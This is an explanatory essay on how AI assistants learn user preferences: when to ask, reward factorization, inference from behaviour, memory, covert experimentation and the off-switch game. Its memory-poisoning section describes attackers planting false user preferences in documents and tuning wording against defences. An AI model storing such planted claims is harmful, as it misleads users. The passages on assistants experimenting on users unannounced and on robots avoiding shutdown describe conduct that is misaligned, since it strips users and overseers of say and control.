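Suppose there are ten details, *p* is 5% and the two types are equally common. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets half the details right on average, for a utility of 5. If it asks about the greeting and writes the rest in the matching style, each remaining guess is right with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%, and the utility rises to 9 × 0.905, or about 8.1. A second question would lower it to 7.2. If the second answer agreed with the first, the assistant would write the same email, and if it disagreed, each remaining guess would have only a 50% chance of being right. Once *p* exceeds one-third, the assistant does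 better to ask nothing, because a user's type is then too weak a predictor of the details.

The result is very different if 90% of users are the polite type.

| | Polite type (90%) | Direct type (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask nothing and write a polite email | 9.5 | 0.5 | 8.6 |
| Ask one question and follow the answer | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |

An assistant that maximises average utility asks nothing. Asking would raise a direct user's utility by 7.6 points and lower a polite user's by only 1.4, but there are nine times as many polite users. With thirty details instead of ten, asking would raise average utility, because one answer would improve many more guesses.

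Park and colleagues also consider assistants that give extra weight to the users who do worst. As that weight grows from zero, the best number of questions can rise, and the assistant may hedge by mixing the two styles. With extreme weight on the worst case, the best number falls back to zero, because some possible user always has tastes opposite to every guess and gets a utility of 0 however many questions the assistant asks. This result follows from treating a question as being as bad as a mistake, and it is a weak reason for a real assistant not to ask.

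One test of the idea used 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked. A program looked up a person's view of some kinds and guessed the others. Each lookup counted as a question and took 0.3 off the person's utility, while each wrong guess took off 1. Average utility did not rise above its starting level until the third question, so an assistant that looked only one question ahead would have asked nothing. Average utility peaked at four questions. Because a question took off less than a mistake did, putting more weight on the worst-off people raised the best number of questions to nine and then to all ten, which gives everyone exactly 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7.

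The test supports the claim that an assistant's best number of questions depends on how much its designers care about atypical users. It is weaker evidence about the right number for real people, because nobody had to answer any questions and the penalty of 0.3 was an assumption. Park and colleagues also assume in their theory that the assistant knows the population exactly. Arcanjo and colleagues cite earlier work in which starting from preferences invented by a language model did harm when they did not match those of real users.

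### A personal reward model from a few comparisons

Most people do not fit neatly into one of two types. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, instead describe each user's tastes as a weighted mix of shared components. User *i*'s reward for reply *y* to prompt *x* is

rᵢ(x, y) = Σⱼ λᵢⱼ φⱼ(x, y).

Everyone shares the same components φⱼ, which a neural network learns from many people's choices between pairs of replies. These components come to resemble qualities such as formality or conciseness. Only the weights λᵢⱼ differ between users, so the method can give each user their own reward function by learning a handful of new numbers, whereas training on pooled preferences gives everyone the same function. In one test, adding components beyond the sixth brought little improvement.

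Suppose one reply scores 1.0 for conciseness and 0.2 for formality, and another scores 0.3 and 0.9. A user with weights of 2 on conciseness and 0.5 on formality gives the replies rewards of 2.1 and 1.05. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this user picks the first reply 74% of the time, compared with 26% for a user with the weights reversed.

To find a new user's weights, the program shows pairs of replies and asks which is better. It picks the pairs for which it is least able to predict the user's choice, then re-estimates the weights. Fifteen pairs chosen this way were as useful as more than forty random ones.

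*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that uses no data from other people. It generates 20 text replies or 40 images for a single request and uses comparisons to find the one the user likes best. It treats every choice as correct, so each comparison rules out all the tastes that conflict with it. In the table, a win means the judge preferred the personalised result to an ordinary one.

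| Study | Who judged | Comparisons | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenfeld and colleagues, text | Simulated users | 5 / 10 / 20 | 77% / 83% / 85% |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, text | 28 volunteers | 15 | 67% |
| Pădurean and colleagues, food advice | Online workers | 5 / 10 | 79.2% / 85.8% |
| Pădurean and colleagues, images | Online workers | 10 / 20 | 79.8% / 82.4% |

The online workers in these rows judged by their own tastes and were part of a study with 960 participants. Choosing pairs carefully helped more with food than with images. Random pairs reached 76.7% after ten comparisons for food and 79.2% after twenty for images. The 67% for volunteers is a rough estimate, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%.

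A few comparisons have so far revealed much less about real users than simulations suggest. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that keeps a range of possible weights for each user and narrows it as comparisons accumulate. On simulated users with very diverse tastes, this method predicted new users' choices 95.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for one reward model shared by everyone and 81.1% for the method of Shenfeld and colleagues. On PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of chatbot replies, the new method scored 61.6% and the shared model 60.2%. Real people may be less consistent than simulated ones, or their choices may depend more on the topic than on a stable personal style.

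When tastes do go together, one well-understood answer can still help a lot. In an example from Bose and colleagues, a simulated user rejects a conversational tone. Their program infers that the user probably likes formal definitions and asks about those next. It finds all three of the user's real preferences, whereas a language model trained by reinforcement learning, which asks every user the same five questions, finds none. But with the same learned correlations, choosing questions well instead of at random saved only about one question per user.

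Comparisons also take effort, because the user has to read two replies each time. Pădurean and colleagues' sessions lasted about seven and a half minutes, including the final evaluation, and their method starts over with every request. Few people would spend that long on one dinner suggestion. The effort makes more sense when the assistant can reuse the weights it learns.

### Reading behaviour as evidence

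People reveal what they want without being asked. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats almost any human behaviour as a choice from an often unstated set of options. Someone who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, so the robot should infer that its plan was worse than stopping. If people could have taken a shortcut across a carpet but it is still pristine, they have probably been avoiding it, and the robot should too.

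To turn a choice into evidence, the robot needs a user model. Jeon and colleagues assume that people usually pick better options but sometimes make mistakes:

P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)).

Here C is the set of options, *c* is the one the person chose, *r* is a possible reward function, and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is 0 they choose at random, and when it is large they almost never make a mistake. The assistant can then use Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each reward function given the choice.

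Suppose an assistant sees a new user take the slow train to the coast. As in the first example, 30% of travellers are price-minded, with utilities of 0.5 for the direct train and 0.8 for the slow one. The other 70% are time-minded, with utilities of 0.9 for the direct train and 0.4 for the slow one. The assistant's conclusion should depend on β and C.

| Assumption about the choice | Probability that the user is price-minded |
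|---|---|
| Both trains had seats, β = 4 | 73% |
| Both trains had seats, β = 1 | 39% |
| The direct train was full | 30% |

If the direct train was full, the user had no choice and the assistant has learned nothing about what they prefer. An assistant that doesn't know the train was full, and uses β = 4, will book the slow train next time. If the direct train is full every Friday, the assistant will be 99% sure after three trips that the user is price-minded. More trips will only make it more confident in its mistake, but it could find out the real reason by asking, "Did you take the slow train because it was cheaper?"

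*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a shopper picks a product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one. A robot that overlooks this concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, a robot can be so wrong about which options a person had that it learns the opposite of what they want.

An assistant can also misjudge what people want if it makes a wrong assumption about how they decide. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a simulated person who can see only a few steps ahead and so heads for a nearby reward, unaware of a much better one further off. A robot that assumes the person chooses almost rationally infers that the two rewards are about equally good. In the experiments, using the wrong model of the person made the robot's inferences worse by far more than differences between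 kinds of irrationality did. When the robot knew how a person was irrational, the irrationality sometimes made it easier to infer what they wanted.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small bias in behaviour can, in the worst case, produce an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the error in the assistant's model of the user. Improving the model is therefore usually worthwhile, but an assistant should put less weight on behaviour it can't explain well.

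The way a user responds can be evidence too. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also chosen not to correct it. Similarly, a user who deletes a whole email draft probably objects to more of it than a user who rewrites the first line. They might also have deleted it because they no longer need the email, and the assistant can't tell which from the deletion alone.

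### What a remembered answer is worth

An assistant that stores a user's answer can avoid asking the same question later. Suppose a user in the university town travels once a month. As before, 70% of travellers there prefer cheap trains, and learning the user's preference is worth 2.4 points on the first booking. Before each later trip, there is a 10% chance that the user's taste changes to that of a randomly chosen traveller. The stored answer is then worth 2.94*m* − 0.54 points on a later trip, where *m* is the probability that no such change has happened since the user gave it.

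The stored answer adds 2.1 points on the second trip and 0.6 on the tenth. Over ten trips it adds 13.7 points, compared with 24 if tastes never changed. If asking a question loses 3 points, it is therefore not worth asking for one booking but well worth asking for ten. Once *m* drops below about 18%, which happens by the eighteenth trip, the answer adds nothing, because it is still evidence about the user but too weak to change the booking.

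An answer also loses value when the task changes. Bose and colleagues note that someone may like rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. An assistant that remembers "likes rigour" without recording the subject will apply it to subjects where the user wants something else.

### Changed preferences and corrupted memories

Memory creates another problem when an assistant reads web pages and shared documents. In memory poisoning, someone hides a false statement about the user in a document, hoping that the assistant will store it. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) describes an assistant that has learned that an engineer likes detailed technical explanations. In the sixth week, it reads that the engineer now wants short summaries with no code. The engineer may have become a manager, or may want brevity only in daily meetings. The remark may also have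 been sarcastic, or an attacker may have planted it in a file.

The CAPTURE system keeps three kinds of belief about the user, which fade at different speeds. At the base rates, a stable value keeps 91% of its weight after nine days without new evidence, a preference tied to a project or setting keeps 41%, and a passing goal keeps 1%. When a new statement conflicts with an old belief, the system can keep the old belief, add a new one, limit the old one to certain situations, replace it, set the new statement aside until more evidence arrives, or ask the user. A statement that has been set aside can't affect any reply, and the system drops it after 14 days if nothing confirms it.

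Hossain and colleagues prove that there is a limit to what any system can do without asking. Consider a rule that looks only at where a statement came from and how long ago the user last confirmed the old preference. If an attacker can make false statements look exactly like genuine ones in both respects, a rule that accepts 80% of genuine changes must also accept 80% of false ones. In general, against the best attacker,

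false statements accepted + genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ.

Both terms on the left are rates, and δ measures how much the two kinds of statement differ in the information the rule uses. It is 0 if that information is identical for both kinds and 1 if it always distinguishes them. Including the full history can make them easier to distinguish, but some overlap may remain.

Asking can get past this limit because it brings in new information. Let *e* be the chance of a mistake if the assistant decides without asking, κ the cost of a question when a mistake costs 1, and ε the chance that the answer is wrong. An assistant that acts on whatever answer it gets should ask when

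e > κ + ε.

Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong decision and 0.1 for a question, and 5% of answers are wrong. Asking then has an average loss of 0.15. An assistant that is 70% sure a change is genuine should ask, because deciding alone has an expected loss of 0.3. If it is 90% sure, that loss falls to 0.1 and it should decide alone. Hossain and colleagues also prove that if the best possible rule without questions has an average error above the sum of the question penalty and the answer error rate, even an assistant that always asks will do better than any rule that never asks.

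The proof assumes that accepting a false statement is as bad as rejecting a true one, and that attackers can't tamper with the answer. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is partly circular, because they define a genuine change partly by what the user later confirms. The proof shows that asking helps if the answer is accurate enough and the question is not too burdensome, but not that real users' answers are accurate enough.

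CAPTURE asks when it is too uncertain about which of the six actions to take. Like other confidence rules, this one doesn't depend on the stakes. Hossain and colleagues set the uncertainty threshold to allow at most one question in every twelve interactions. They tested the system on 480 simulated histories and compared it with simpler methods.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Attacks that succeeded | Jokes, typos and weak hints stored as changes |
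|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the newest statement | 85.7% | 51.6% | 41.2% |
| Trust only the user's own messages | 74.1% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Train on the same examples, without the three kinds of belief | 82.1% | 15.9% | 12.4% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 8.9% |

Most of the improvement came from training on labelled examples, since the third method had the same training and did almost as well. When users pasted in text that an attacker had written, the attacks succeeded 43.6% of the time against the filter that trusted only the user's messages, compared with 17.5% against CAPTURE. But when the attacker had a copy of CAPTURE and could search for the most convincing wording, the two filters did about equally well, with attacks succeeding 24.7% of the time against CAPTURE and 22.1% against the other filter.

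CAPTURE asked a question in 7.8% of turns. Without questions, the share of genuine changes it followed fell by 3.6 percentage points. Hossain and colleagues also recorded 40 people using an assistant for two to three weeks, then replayed the histories with attacks added. CAPTURE kept most of its lead over a simpler memory system in the replays, but the answers to its questions came from labels the participants had already provided. The study therefore does not show how well people answer when an assistant interrupts them.

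### Privacy and stereotypes

Inference saves users effort, but an assistant can also infer things that users never chose to share. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) distinguishes remembering what someone said from inferring what they left out. When an employee asks for help with an email requesting sick leave, a language model can guess their job, their relationship with their manager and something about their health. The employee may be happy for the assistant to remember the request but not those guesses. Memories can also be very personal. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) gives the example of a ChatGPT memory that a user is afraid of failure, especially in major career decisions.

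Another risk of guessing a user's demographic group is that the guess may persist after the user contradicts it. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) put stereotypical cues into artificial conversations and found that language models inferred users' demographic groups from them. For some groups, the inference persisted even after the user had said they belonged to a different one. A sensible assistant would give that statement far more weight than the cues. Neplenbroek and colleagues largely corrected the problem by adjusting the models' internal representations to match the stated identity. They also cite earlier findings that models give worse answers to users they infer to be from minority groups.

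The assistant can therefore misjudge what a minority user wants in two ways. If it knows nothing about them, it will guess what the majority wants. If it guesses their group, it may apply a stereotype that does not fit, because even accurate statistics about a group will be wrong about many of its members.

Questions can also intrude on privacy, but how much they do depends partly on their wording. An assistant booking a train can ask whether the user needs step-free access without asking about a disability. Park and colleagues similarly suggest asking travellers about particular activities, since some would rather not reveal how much money they have. The assistant may still be able to infer the sensitive fact from the answers, so what it stores matters too. For booking trains, it is enough to store "needs step-free access". Hossain and colleagues configured CAPTURE not to store claims about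 protected characteristics and to let users see, change and delete everything it stores.

An assistant can also state its guess, for example by mentioning that it has written an email formally. This spares most users a question, but people with unusual tastes do most of the correcting. Someone who likes short, direct emails may have to correct a formal one every week, and would be better off answering one question if the assistant remembers the answer.

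## When may the assistant learn by trying something?

When an assistant tries something partly to see how the user reacts, it can be more or less open about the experiment. It might openly offer two drafts of a letter and ask which is better. It might finish the job, say what it did and invite the user to object. Or it might vary its behaviour without telling anyone, for example by shortening its replies for a week and recording whether the user asks more follow-up questions. Users spend less effort on an experiment when they know less about it, but they also have less say in it.

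### Showing several drafts

Suppose someone asks for a wedding toast. The assistant thinks there is a 60% chance they want a sentimental one and a 40% chance they want a funny one, and it can write three drafts.

| Draft | Utility if the user wants sentimental | Utility if the user wants funny | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentimental | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Sentimental with one joke | 9 | 3 | 6.6 |
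| Funny | 1 | 10 | 4.6 |

If the assistant can show two drafts, it might choose the two with the highest expected utility, which are both sentimental. Users who pick the better of these get an average utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. With one sentimental draft and one funny draft, the average is 10, because every user finds one they like.

The assistant can find out whether a user wants a sentimental or a funny toast by offering two sentimental drafts, one of which includes a joke. Users who want a funny toast will pick the draft with the joke, but they then have to wait for a second round to get a funny one. If the assistant offers one sentimental draft and one funny draft, it learns the same thing and the user already has a good toast.

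Viappiani and Boutilier (2011), in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries*, prove that this is no coincidence. A set of *k* options has one value as a recommendation, which is the expected utility of the option the user picks from it. It has another as a question, which is the expected utility of what the assistant would recommend after seeing the pick. The proof compares the two in these steps:

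1. Take any set S and use it purely as a question. For each option the user might pick, work out what the assistant would recommend next, and put those recommendations into a new set, T(S).
2. A user who sees T(S) can take the option that the assistant would have recommended after their answer, or another that they like even more. So T(S) is worth at least as much as a recommendation as S is as a question.
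3. The best recommendation set, S*, is worth at least as much as T(S), and therefore at least as much as S is as a question.
4. S* is also worth at least as much as a question as it is as a recommendation, because the assistant can always just give users what they picked.

So no set of the same size makes a better question than S*. In the example, if S is the two sentimental drafts, T(S) is the sentimental draft and the funny one.

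Here the system does not have to trade off exploiting what it already knows against exploring to learn more, although computer scientists usually expect that it would. The user can therefore stop at any point and still have good options. The result also saves computation. In a problem with 506 options, an exact search for the best question took two weeks. Replacing S with T(S) until nothing changed took a twentieth of a second, although this shortcut can settle on a set that is not the best.

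The theorem holds when the number of options is fixed, the assistant looks only one question ahead, and users always pick the option that is best for them. If users are more likely to choose wrongly when two options are close in value, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the best recommendation set is only a nearly optimal question. Viappiani and Boutilier also prove a version for systems that don't use probabilities and try to minimise the largest possible regret.

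Showing options can help even a myopic assistant. In the earlier choice between a museum visit and a fishing trip, neither question had any value by itself. If the assistant instead shows both outings and mentions the boat and the five o'clock start, the user can consider both conditions together, and that single choice adds the full 1.25 points.

The theorem also assumes that a set of options is worth as much as its best one, which ignores the effort of reading the others. Reading a second toast takes a minute, while answering "Funny or sentimental?" takes someone who knows the answer a few seconds and leads to the same result. Drafts are more useful for people who can recognise what they want but can't describe it.

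### Judging what one has just tried

People can judge a toast by reading it, but they find it harder to judge a room temperature or a flat from a description. Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, cite figures showing that home buyers visit ten homes on average over five months, and that about 80% know whether a home is right for them as soon as they step inside.

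Perrault and Boutilier build this into the user model by letting the cost and accuracy of an answer depend on what the user has recently experienced. When a user compares two conditions *x* and *y*, the size of the error in their answer is

a + b · [d(x, y) + min over past conditions z of (1 + δ)^age · (d(x, z) + d(y, z))].

Here *d* measures how much two conditions differ, *a* and *b* are constants, and older experiences count as more distant. Suppose the system asks someone to compare 19°C with 21°C, which differ by 2. If the room is now at 20°C, the second part is 1 + 1 = 2, making 4 in the brackets. If the user has felt only 27°C lately, the second part is 8 + 6 = 14, making 16. If they were last at 20°C seventy hours ago and δ is 1% an hour, the brackets come to about 6. The effort of answering follows the same pattern, but more is added when the user can hardly tell the two conditions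 apart.

In such a model, an assistant may have reason to give the user an experience just so they can answer a question. Perrault and Boutilier give an extreme example in which the user can say what they like only in one situation, which is burdensome to reach. An assistant that never goes there can do arbitrarily worse than one that does.

They tested the idea on simulated households, using real weather and electricity prices from Austin, Texas. The program controlled the heating and cooling for 1,000 hours and could ask the user how much money they would have to save to accept, say, one degree more for an hour. In the last column, earlier hours count more, and the weight given to an hour's comfort halves about every three days.

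| Strategy | Questions | Total value after costs | Value with early hours weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | $514 | $57 |
| Ask every hour | About 1,000 | $664 | $48 |
| Ask every hour until 200 questions | 200 | $861 | $55 |
| Ask when the value exceeds the cost | About 180 | $892 | $65 |
| Know the user's tastes from the start | 0 | $1,248 | $125 |

Asking 200 questions at the start did nearly as well over the whole period as weighing whether to ask each one. When early hours counted more, asking them all at the start did slightly worse than leaving the heating and cooling alone. In a longer test that ran from winter to summer and back, the program that weighed its questions asked more when summer arrived but not when winter returned, because it had already learned what the user liked in the cold.

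The simulated users became less accurate and found questions harder exactly as the formula assumes, so the test cannot show that real people behave this way. The program also did not have to change the temperature just to ask about it, and Perrault and Boutilier acknowledge that heating gives little reason to do so. Their results therefore support asking at the right moment more than changing the temperature to create that moment.

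An assistant that books trains could use the same timing. When the user steps off the slow train, it could ask, "Would you have paid £26 to get here ninety minutes sooner?" The answer comes too late for this trip, but it is probably more reliable than one given a week before travelling, and the assistant can use it when booking the next one.

### Helping people find out what they like

Sometimes asking won't help, because the user can't know the answer until they try the option. Suppose a user's usual café is worth 6 points to them per visit, and half of all people would value a new café at 9 and the other half at 1. The new café's expected utility is 5, so the first visit loses 1 point on average. If the user likes it, they gain 3 points on each later visit, and if they don't, they go back to their usual café. Each later visit therefore gains 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points on average, so the trial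 is worthwhile if the user will eat out at least once more after it.

Chan and colleagues model this problem as an assistive multi-armed bandit. In an ordinary multi-armed bandit, a player faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to learn which is best by pulling their arms. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm in each round, and the robot pulls either that arm or another. Only the human sees the payout, so the robot has to learn about the human's tastes from later suggestions.

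Chan and colleagues prove that a robot can help without ever seeing a payout, provided the arm with the best average so far is the one the human suggests most often. The robot pulls every arm on a schedule, less and less often but never stopping, and otherwise follows the human's most frequent suggestion. The scheduled pulls give the human enough experience to judge the arms, and in the long run the pair spends almost all its time on the best one.

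The theorem that Chan later named as the main result concerns a robot that assumes the human already knows what they like, when they are in fact still learning. The robot always pulls the arm the human has suggested most. If the human always suggests whatever has seemed best so far, in some cases the pair may settle on the worse arm and never leave it. In the café example, a user who would love the new place might first go there on a bad day. They would then return to the usual café, the assistant would learn to book it, and neither of them would try the new one again.

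In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, this mistake often made the robot worse than no help. One simulated human suggested the arm that had done best so far 90% of the time and a random arm otherwise. A robot trained to expect this behaviour raised the number of successful pulls by 2.1, while one trained to expect someone who already knew their own tastes lowered it by 4.0. The second robot treats a suggestion to try something new as an error, so it tends to overrule the suggestions that the human could learn from.

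A human who learns badly alone can still be easy to help. One simulated human stayed with an arm after a success and switched after a failure. With a robot's help, this human fell only 3.5 successes short of always pulling the best arm, while the best unaided learner fell 3.2 short. Each of the human's suggestions showed the robot whether the last pull had succeeded, so the robot could learn for both of them. An assistant can learn in much the same way from a user who reliably reacts to what they have just tried.

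Chan and colleagues let the robot choose between pulling an arm itself and letting the human pull one. The robot learned to pull all the arms first so that the human could see the reward from each, then watch which arm the human chose, and finally repeat that choice.

Every human in these experiments was simulated by a short program. Years later, in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, Chan stands by the idea that people often discover their preferences by experiencing things, but suggests that the setting may be too simple to be interesting. Chan adds that the original work gave no clear way to build the idea into practical systems, and that even a toy experiment with data from real people would have made it much stronger. These criticisms seem fair, but the theorem is still a good reason for an assistant not to treat every unusual choice as a mistake.

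### Acting first and inviting correction

An assistant can also do the job, say what it did, and fix it if the user objects. Suppose that users in the university town answer questions truthfully. If the assistant asks, every user loses 1 point for the question but gets the right train. If it books the cheap train without asking, the 70% of users who prefer cheap trains lose nothing, and the other 30% have to complain and wait for a new booking.

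Let *r* be the cost of correcting and redoing the booking. If every user notices the mistake, acting first loses 0.3*r* on average, so it beats asking when *r* is below about 3.3. But some users won't notice until they are on the wrong train. If *q* is the probability of a mistake, *n* the share of mistakes that users notice in time and L the loss from an uncorrected one, the average loss is

q · [n · r + (1 − n) · L].

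Here *q* is 0.3, and L is 10 − 2 = 8, the utility that someone who prefers fast trains loses by taking the cheap one.

| Cost of correcting | Mistakes noticed | Average loss from acting first | Loss from asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 0.6 | 1 | Act |
| 8 | All | 2.4 | 1 | Ask |
| 2 | Half | 1.5 | 1 | Ask |

In the second case, a correction loses as much as the mistake itself, so the user gains nothing by correcting it instead of taking the wrong train. In the third, a correction loses little, but too many people miss the chance to make one. If the penalty for a correction is 2, acting first beats asking only if users notice more than about 78% of mistakes. REVOIR's trade of fewer questions for more corrections also depends on how many mistakes users notice.

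An assistant can make mistakes easier to notice by saying what it assumed, for example, "I've booked the cheaper, slower train. You can change it free of charge until six." Suppose reading this message adds 0.1 points to each user's loss, and everyone with a wrong booking then notices it. The average loss falls from 1.5 to 0.7, which makes acting first the better choice again.

The best first action can also differ from the best guess about what the user wants. Suppose changing a cheap ticket loses the user 8 points, but the fast ticket is refundable and changing it loses 1. If the assistant books the fast train for everyone, 70% of users will need a change, but the average loss is only 0.7 points, compared with 1 for asking and 2.4 for booking the cheap train. However, a traveller who prefers cheap trains loses 6 points if they don't notice the wrong booking, so asking becomes better once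 more than about 9% of them miss it.

Silence after a booking is only partial evidence that the user approves, because users don't notice every mistake. If an assistant is 70% confident that a user prefers cheap trains, and users notice only half of the mistakes, there is a 70% chance that the user stays silent because the cheap train was right and a 15% chance that they stay silent although it was wrong. Silence should therefore raise the assistant's confidence from 70% to 82%. An assistant that took silence as approval would be certain after one trip and might never ask again.

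As with the formal emails, acting first also leaves all the correcting to people with the less common preference. Some actions can't be corrected. An assistant can hold a seat or leave an email in the drafts folder while it waits for an objection, but it can't take back an email that the recipient has read.

### Varying behaviour without saying so

Technology companies often experiment on their users. In what Felten (2015) calls an A/B experiment, a company divides users at random into groups, shows each group different content or features, and records whether the groups respond differently. The company mostly learns about people in general. An assistant could do something similar with one person by alternating long and short replies and seeing which ones the user acts on. Neither experiment interrupts anyone, and users who don't know about it can't change their behaviour to suit it, but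 they also can't refuse to take part.

The best-known dispute concerns an experiment that Facebook ran for a week in January 2012 on 689,003 people. Facebook showed some of them fewer of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and showed others fewer that contained negative words. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two academic colleagues, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, then counted the positive and negative words in what these people wrote. Among people shown fewer positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Showing people fewer negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size.

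The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy when they joined as informed consent. The ethics board at Cornell University, where Hancock worked, decided that the study fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. Soon after the journal PNAS published the results in 2014, its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out. But he noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the Common Rule, the US federal policy that protects people who take part in research.

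Grimmelmann (2015) argues in *The Law and Ethics of Experiments on Social Media Users* that experiments on users without their consent or institutional oversight raise serious legal and ethical concerns. He and Leslie Meltzer Henry, a fellow law professor, had already written to Maryland's attorney general about Facebook and OkCupid, a dating site that had told some users false things about how compatible they were with potential dates. According to MediaPost, they relied on a 2002 Maryland law that, on their reading, requires anyone doing research on people to describe the experiment, disclose the risks and let them opt out. UM Carey Law's *Was Facebook’s Secret Experiment Illegal?* reports that both companies denied wrongdoing.

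### The case for routine testing

Applying research rules to every product test would have odd results. Techdirt's *Law Professor Claims Any Internet Company 'Research' On Users Without Review Board* calls the consequences of Grimmelmann's reading nonsensical, since a great deal of ordinary testing would be illegal without a review board's approval. *The Facebook study and the Common Rule* (2014) describes two decades of debate over whether private companies should remain exempt. President Clinton and others favoured ending the exemption for moral reasons, but the prevailing view was that wider rules would be cumbersome and hard to enforce, especially since most of the studies would carry little risk.

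There is also a good argument that testing is safer than not testing. If a company thinks shorter replies are better, it could give them to everyone, and few people would say it needed users' consent. Giving them to 1% of users first exposes far fewer people to a possible mistake and makes the company more likely to discover one, so it would be strange to forbid the test but allow the full rollout. Michelle Meyer gave corporate experimentation "two cheers" in the same issue of the Colorado Technology Law Journal (2015) as Grimmelmann's article.

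This defence works best when the company could honestly offer either version to everyone. It covers reply length and menu order, but not OkCupid's false scores, because no honest dating site would give all its users false scores. That deception is objectionable whether or not anyone measures its effect. Dickinson (2024) makes a similar distinction about online fraud in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*. He argues that broad restrictions on the tools companies use to tailor their products would impede good uses as well as bad ones, and that the law should focus on enforcing existing rules against deception.

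### Who bears the risk and who benefits

An experiment may be unfair to the people in it even if its total gains exceed its total losses. Suppose a company tries a new way of replying on 1,000 users, who each lose 1 point. From the results, it learns how to make its assistant 0.1 points better for each of a million users, including those 1,000. The total gain is 100,000 points and the total loss is 1,000. But the 1,000 users still end up 0.9 points worse off, and they never agreed to the experiment.

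An assistant playing an assistance game with one user would not run this experiment, because only that user's reward counts. It would suggest the new café to someone who will be eating out for months, but not to a tourist leaving tomorrow, even if the tourist's reaction would help it advise other people. A company that trains one assistant for everyone has a reason to experiment on the tourist too. If users believe the assistant is working only for them, the company should tell them when it is not.

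By this standard, the Facebook study did poorly even though its average effects were tiny. The people in it bore whatever risk there was, and the researchers learned about people in general. A small average effect also doesn't rule out serious harm to some of them, such as someone who was already depressed and saw fewer cheerful posts from friends that week.

The risk is smallest when the assistant has no idea which option is better. If it is 57% sure that a traveller in the university town prefers cheap trains, the two bookings are equally good on average, so it can try either without expecting a worse result. That is easier to defend than trying something it expects to be worse. But options that are equally good on average can still carry different risks. A trial of two medicines needs the patient's agreement even if doctors have no idea which is better, because a bad result could do lasting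 harm.

In an ordinary A/B experiment, a person at the company chooses the versions and can show them to a reviewer. An assistant that plans its own experiments may choose a different experiment for each user in the middle of a conversation. In *Exploring or Exploiting* (2016), Bird, Barocas and colleagues called this autonomous experimentation. They considered the ethical questions urgent because such systems were reaching services that large populations depend on, including transport. Members of the same group wrote in Microsoft's *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation* that there had been very little debate, even among scientists, about how designers plan these experiments and how the experiments affect people.

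Users could agree in advance to limits on what an assistant may try, because they can't approve experiments it has not yet thought of, and asking before each one would bring back the interruptions that experimenting was supposed to avoid. Someone might let an assistant vary the length and tone of its replies, and suggest an unfamiliar restaurant once a month, but not experiment with their money, their health or messages to other people. The assistant could keep a list of what it had tried, which the user could read at any time, so they could object if the trials seemed to be changing their tastes instead of revealing them.

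A user can give such consent with a simple switch. *Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) describes a film recommender that suggests kinds of film the user seldom watches, but only when the user turns this on. Two-thirds of the list then comes from unfamiliar kinds by default. Bianchi tested it on 300 simulated users, played by a language model that saw each user's viewing history and chose between lists made with the switch on and off. With a history of 50 films and lists of five, 72.7% preferred the exploratory list, but only 37.7% did with a history of ten films and lists of ten.

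These figures are weak evidence about what people want, because the simulated users were mostly choosing between two poor lists. With the switch on or off, at most 3% of the lists contained any film that the real person behind the history had rated highly, compared with 65% to 80% for a standard recommender. The switch is still a good idea, because it shows people that the system is experimenting and lets them stop the experiment when they just want a film they will like.

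## When should the assistant leave the decision to the user?

When an assistant defers, the user's decision is final, whereas an assistant that only asks can still ignore the answer. Neth (2025) points out in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that deferring therefore takes away the option of going ahead after a refusal. This can make the result worse if the user decides badly.

### The off-switch game

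The best-known mathematical argument for deferring comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. They wanted to know when a robot would let a person switch it off, given that a robot can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, once it is off. Their game is a very small assistance game. The robot has one action in mind and can do one of three things:

- act at once, which gives the human a utility U that the robot doesn't know;
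- switch itself off, which gives a utility of 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, for a utility of U, or switch the robot off, for a utility of 0.

For a booking assistant, switching off need mean no more than turning down the proposal.

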